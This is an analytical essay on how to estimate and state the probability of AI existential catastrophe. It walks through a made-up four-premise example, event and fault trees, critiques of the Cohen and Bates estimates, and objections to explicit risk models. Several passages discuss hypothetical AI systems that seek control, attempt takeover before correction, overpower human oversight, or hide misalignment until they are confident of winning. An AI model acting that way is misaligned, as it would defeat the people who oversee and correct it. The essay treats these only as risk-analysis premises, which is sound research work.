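The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but it leaves out a future in which AI holds all the power and keeps billions of people in comfort. Although the definition was written down, one participant later remembered the question as being about literal extinction, and another reader had to look it up.

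Nobody can wait a million years to check whether a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it is. They recommend that anyone who is actually estimating the chance of no recovery by that date say so.

Leaving the date out of a risk estimate also causes confusion. AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers about "future AI advances" without giving a deadline, in a question that Kauk reprints word for word. If the risk were a constant 0.1% a year, the total would be about 3% over thirty years, 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Two researchers who agreed on the annual risk could therefore answer 3% and 63% because they had different periods in mind.

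To see how the steps fit together, take an invented example, in which all the figures are made up. An analyst wants to estimate the probability of the following outcome, given that at least one company deploys an AGI before 2040:

*By the end of 2060, because of AI, either fewer than 100 million people are alive, or for at least five years no human government or other group has been able to overrule the AI systems that run the economy and the armed forces.*

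This wording makes some choices explicit. A dictator who rules the world with an obedient AGI doesn't count, because a human can still overrule the AI. A disaster that kills seven billion people doesn't count either if a billion survive and stay in control. A reader who thinks these should count can change the threshold and redo the calculation.

### Where the AI comes from

The analyst needs a premise about the AI's goals, and to state it she should describe the process that would produce the AI. In her example, developers train a model on human writing, use reinforcement learning to make it good at long tasks, test it, and release it while rivals are close behind. She then has to estimate how often such a process would produce an AI that would take control if it could. Experiments on trained models are evidence about this. The claim that very few possible goals are acceptable is at best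 a starting point, because it isn't about any AI that somebody will build.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, when they examined the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as they would a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether a system is safe enough to use. They first had to ask whether the system in question was today's most advanced models, a future superintelligence, or the companies and states that keep producing stronger models. They thought people could describe today's models and those companies and states reasonably well, but could describe a superintelligence only by making assumptions about it.

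The argument is limited to current training techniques. Anyone who makes a claim like this should say in advance which changes to training would count as a new technique. Otherwise, if an AGI turns out to be safe, they can say that its developers used a new technique.

### Premises and numbers

Swoboda and colleagues restated popular arguments against worrying about AI and asked separately whether each conclusion follows from its premises and whether the premises are true. It makes sense to answer the first question before assigning any probabilities, because even accurate probabilities can't make up for a missing step in the argument.

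The analyst's premises are:

| Premise | Probability, given AGI before 2040 and the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers let some AGI systems run long projects with little supervision | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of these systems has a goal that would lead it to take control if it expected to succeed | 30% | 24% |
| Such a system makes a serious attempt before anyone finds and corrects the fault | 40% | 9.6% |
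| The attempt brings about the outcome by the end of 2060 | 50% | 4.8% |

So

P(all four premises hold) = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.048

If all four premises are true, the outcome has happened, so the conclusion follows. It wouldn't follow if the last premise were only that the attempt succeeds, because people might win back control within a month.

The 50% in the last row is the chance of winning for an AGI that had a lot of freedom, wasn't caught, and decided to make an attempt. Such an AGI may be much more likely to win than a typical one.

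Engineers have long used diagrams for this kind of reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two. An event tree starts with an event, such as a nuclear reactor losing its coolant, and branches forward, with a probability at each branch. A fault tree starts with the failure and works back to its possible causes. The analyst's table is a single path through an event tree. According to the report, scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated, but there are few methods for assigning them probabilities. Scenario writers usually leave the uncertainty implicit in a narrative or in the choice of several scenarios.

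### Other routes to the same outcome

The 4.8% covers only one route. If one of the four premises is false, the outcome could still come about in some other way. Let *R* mean that all four premises hold. Then

P(outcome) = P(*R*) + P(not *R*) × P(outcome | not *R*)

If the analyst puts the last term at 3%, the total is 0.048 + 0.952 × 0.03, or about 7.7%. The other routes therefore raise the 4.8% estimate by more than half.

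To judge whether 3% is reasonable, she needs to know roughly what it includes. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five groups, according to who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself or nobody. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, for example, belongs in one of these groups but not in the analyst's table. Some events might fit several groups, since a state and an AI could both intend to kill, and she should count these only once.

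This classification covers only killing, so it leaves out outcomes in which people slowly lose control but survive. Sienicki and Sienicki include these by splitting existential risk into two terms, one for outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one for those that don't. In the second kind, people might hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. An author who leaves out the second term is assuming that its probability is zero.

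### Which number matters most?

The analyst isn't equally sure of all her figures. She gives each premise a low and a high value that she would find believable, and changes one at a time while keeping the others fixed:

| Premise | Range | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|---|
| Little supervision | 60% to 95% | 3.6% to 5.7% |
| A goal that would lead to a takeover | 5% to 90% | 0.8% to 14.4% |
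| An attempt before anyone corrects the fault | 20% to 60% | 2.4% to 7.2% |
| The attempt brings about the outcome | 30% to 70% | 2.9% to 6.7% |

Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, so no premise is inherently more important than the others. The premise about goals matters most here because she knows least about it, so research on it would help her most, provided the research can narrow the range.

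This is also why she should say what would change each number. Hickman argues that forecasts of existential risk help policymakers largely by identifying the precursors of a catastrophe, and that the exact P(doom) figures matter less. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest several narrower probabilities that researchers can study now, including the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still act on it, and the chance that they stop it if they detect it in time. These two bear directly on the analyst's last two premises, although results from today's systems may not carry over to stronger ones.

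For the premise about goals, suppose that an independent team can audit the systems by reading their internals. If a dangerous goal is present, the audit finds it 70% of the time. If there is none, it raises a false alarm 10% of the time. She can work out in advance what she would conclude:

| Result of the audit | Chance of this result | New probability of a dangerous goal | Chance that all four premises hold |
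|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | 72% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Reports a dangerous goal | 28% | 75% | 12% |

The average of 2% and 12%, weighted by the chances in the table, is 4.8%, the figure she started with. The two must match, because if she expected the audit to lower her estimate on average, she should have lowered it already.

The calculation simplifies by keeping the other premises fixed. If the audit reports a dangerous goal, developers may remove that goal before the system makes an attempt, and the 40% should then fall. But the table already shows that the audit could affect a decision, because a safety measure that halves the risk, but has drawbacks as bad as 5 percentage points of added risk, is worth having when the risk is 12% but not when it is 2%.

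### Two entries in one contest

Real attempts to estimate AI risk follow parts of this procedure. In 2022, a grant-maker called the Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates. It put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15% if people built AGI by 2070. One entrant argued for at least 39% and another for 1.6%.

The higher figure comes from Michael Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In an earlier paper, Cohen had identified six assumptions from which, he argued, it follows that a sufficiently advanced AI planning far ahead in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. The first is that such an AI would be at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about how its environment works. In the essay he lists routes to survival and gives each a deliberately optimistic probability:

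| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban the dangerous kinds of AI and enforce the ban | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using ordinary means or weaker AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using a very advanced AI that stays safe | 13% |
| Hardly anyone runs such AI carelessly, even though nobody stops them | 3% |
| All the AIs that careless people run happen to break at least one assumption | 10% |
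| Total | 61% |

The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances, however they are related. So if the figures are right, the chance of catastrophe is at least 39%. If the routes were independent, it would be about 52%. Cohen therefore avoids the problem of dependence that makes most long lists hard to interpret. He is also clear about dates, since he assumes AGI by 2070 and sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

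The minimum holds only if the list is complete. If it omits a route to survival with a 15% chance, the minimum falls from 39% to 24%. The minimum also depends on his earlier argument that nobody survives if all six assumptions hold. He defends parts of that argument with cases that others can examine. For example, he imagines an AI that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. He argues that it could do well only by working out what produces the reward and then deliberately pursuing it.

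The lower figure is from Bates, who asked 42 people for a probability for each of the six premises in Carlsmith's structure. A program then picked one answer for each premise at random, usually from six different people, and multiplied them. It repeated this 5,000 times, and about half of the products were below 3%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean calculated from the odds, which gives the few very high results much less influence than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average, about 9.6%, is the better guide for a decision.

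The simulation is a good way to show how much people's opinions about the inputs vary, but it doesn't show how much the risk varies. Mixing different people's answers also removes any connection between the answers, such as when a person who expects alignment to be hard may also expect an AI to be hard to contain. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers instead, the ordinary average rose to 17.3%.

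The survey also showed where people disagreed. The fourteen respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert differed from the rest mainly on whether people could stop a misaligned AI before it took over. They put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. Bates concluded that this question deserved much more research, a more useful finding than another overall figure.

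### An essay that tried to state everything

In June 2025 another writer set out to explain a P(doom) without leaving any assumption unstated. The writer worked through eleven reasons for thinking that AI won't bring doom, gave probabilities to most of them, and arrived at a baseline of 30.63%. Three further considerations then lowered it. Past predictions of doom have failed, which the writer treated as a factor of 0.75. Superforecasters expect no catastrophe, which gave a factor of 0.2. AI developers and governments don't behave as though they expect one either, and this gave 0.6. The result was

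0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0276

Because the writer showed the calculation, anyone can find the mistake in it. The writer multiplied the baseline probability by three factors that should multiply the odds. The baseline corresponds to odds of about 0.44, which the three factors reduce to 0.04, giving a probability of 3.8% rather than the writer's 2.76%. The difference is small here, but with a baseline of 99% the writer's method would give 9%, when the right answer is 90%.

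The factor of 0.2 matters far more. Without it, the answer is about 17%. The factor relies on the sceptics in the 22-person project, whose median estimate was 0.12%. A reader pointed out that the organisers had sought out sceptical forecasters, so their scepticism is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe.

The dates don't match either. The first of the eleven claims is about whether AGI arrives by 2040, but the conclusion is about doom by 2040. An AGI built in 2039 might not cause a catastrophe until 2045. Readers couldn't have spotted any of these problems if the writer had given only a P(doom) of about 3%.

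### Leaving out the number

Sienicki and Sienicki define their outcomes, separate the routes to them and list what researchers could measure, but they don't estimate the total risk. They think the evidence is too far from the final outcome to support a figure. This avoids false precision, but a government can't tell from their framework whether a costly measure is worthwhile.

A single conditional probability can mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, made up of an 8% chance of one from which humanity would recover and a 2% chance of one from which it wouldn't. The chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, is 80%. Now suppose a safety measure reduces those chances to 2% and 1.5%. The chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, falls to 57%, although both kinds of catastrophe have become less likely. Anyone who looked only at the chance of recovery would conclude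 that the measure had done harm.

Barrett and colleagues give no overall probability either. They break the claim that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe into four parts: such techniques can produce superintelligence, the result won't be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares's call for an immediate international treaty needs two more premises, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it is urgent. They find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two premises far less fully in their book.

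Their most useful proposal is to mark the simplifications in an argument. They call these "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for statements that aren't literally true but are true enough to help people understand something. For each one, they ask whether there is a possible defeater, a reason the argument might fail at that point. For example, the statement that AI's abilities grow with computing power and data has been true enough so far, but they mark it with a possible defeater because the trend may not continue all the way to superintelligence.

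They are less careful with another simplification, that AIs trained by reinforcement learning have the goal of seeking power. They accept it as true enough and list no defeater, on the grounds that training rewards AIs for completing tasks and power helps them do so. But Gallow and Thorstad both deny that an agent will pursue something merely because it would be useful, and this objection should be listed beside the simplification. The method still helps, because it lists the assumption where critics can find it.

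Another simplification on their list is that a powerful misaligned AI won't reveal its misalignment until it is confident of winning. If so, good behaviour isn't evidence of safety, and anyone who accepts this assumption has to say what other evidence would lower their estimate of the risk.

### Do explicit models mislead?

A common objection is that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements. The analyst's 4.8% has two significant digits, but she chose every input herself. Taking the low end of all four ranges gives 0.2%, and taking the high end of all four gives 36%. Both extremes would be unlikely if her errors were unrelated, but someone too gloomy about one premise may well be too gloomy about all of them. She should therefore publish the ranges with the result, and nobody should treat the difference between 4.8% and 6% as meaningful.

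*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues from two premises and uses no numbers. The first is that AI will probably change every aspect of life extremely fast, and the second is that fast change is hard to steer when powerful groups have different interests. It concludes that the result could be very bad for human flourishing. The paper criticises arguments about AI risk for often assuming far too much without saying so, and treats talk of precise P(doom) figures as a distraction. Its own argument is much harder to dispute than any of the longer ones. It supports precautions that would be sensible at almost any level of risk, such as understanding the technology better and having governments that can respond to surprises. But it shows only that a very bad outcome is possible, which is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in two, so it can't settle whether an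 expensive precaution is worthwhile.

Critics also object, correctly, that a model leaves out whatever its author hasn't thought of. A term for "other routes" is only a guess about how much is missing. The analyst could test the guess by asking people who haven't seen her list of routes to write their own, then counting how many of theirs are new to her. The direction of the error is predictable. Forgetting some routes will make the estimated probability of catastrophe too low if she lists routes to catastrophe, and too high if she lists routes to survival, as Cohen does. Someone who gives a P(doom) of 10% without explanation has probably forgotten some routes too, but nobody can tell which ones.

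The most serious objection is that the choice of steps can determine the answer, as a follow-up to the 2022 simulation shows. In the original model, catastrophe happens if an AI gets past a series of obstacles. The revised model instead depends on which event comes first, because researchers may solve alignment, or an unrelated disaster may happen, before the AI catastrophe. In the survey, the median date was 2060 for solving alignment and a few years earlier for catastrophe. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always come too late. When the program drew dates at random from people's answers, the solution sometimes came first. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, with no new evidence about AI.

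Careful work on the inputs wouldn't have revealed that difference. The best protection is to build a second model with a different structure and see whether the two agree. For a quicker check, the analyst can consider the opposite outcome. Her total of 7.7% implies that, if AGI arrives before 2040, the odds are about 12 to 1 against the outcome she described happening by the end of 2060. If she wouldn't accept those odds after thinking directly about how people might avoid that outcome, she should look for the input she doesn't believe.
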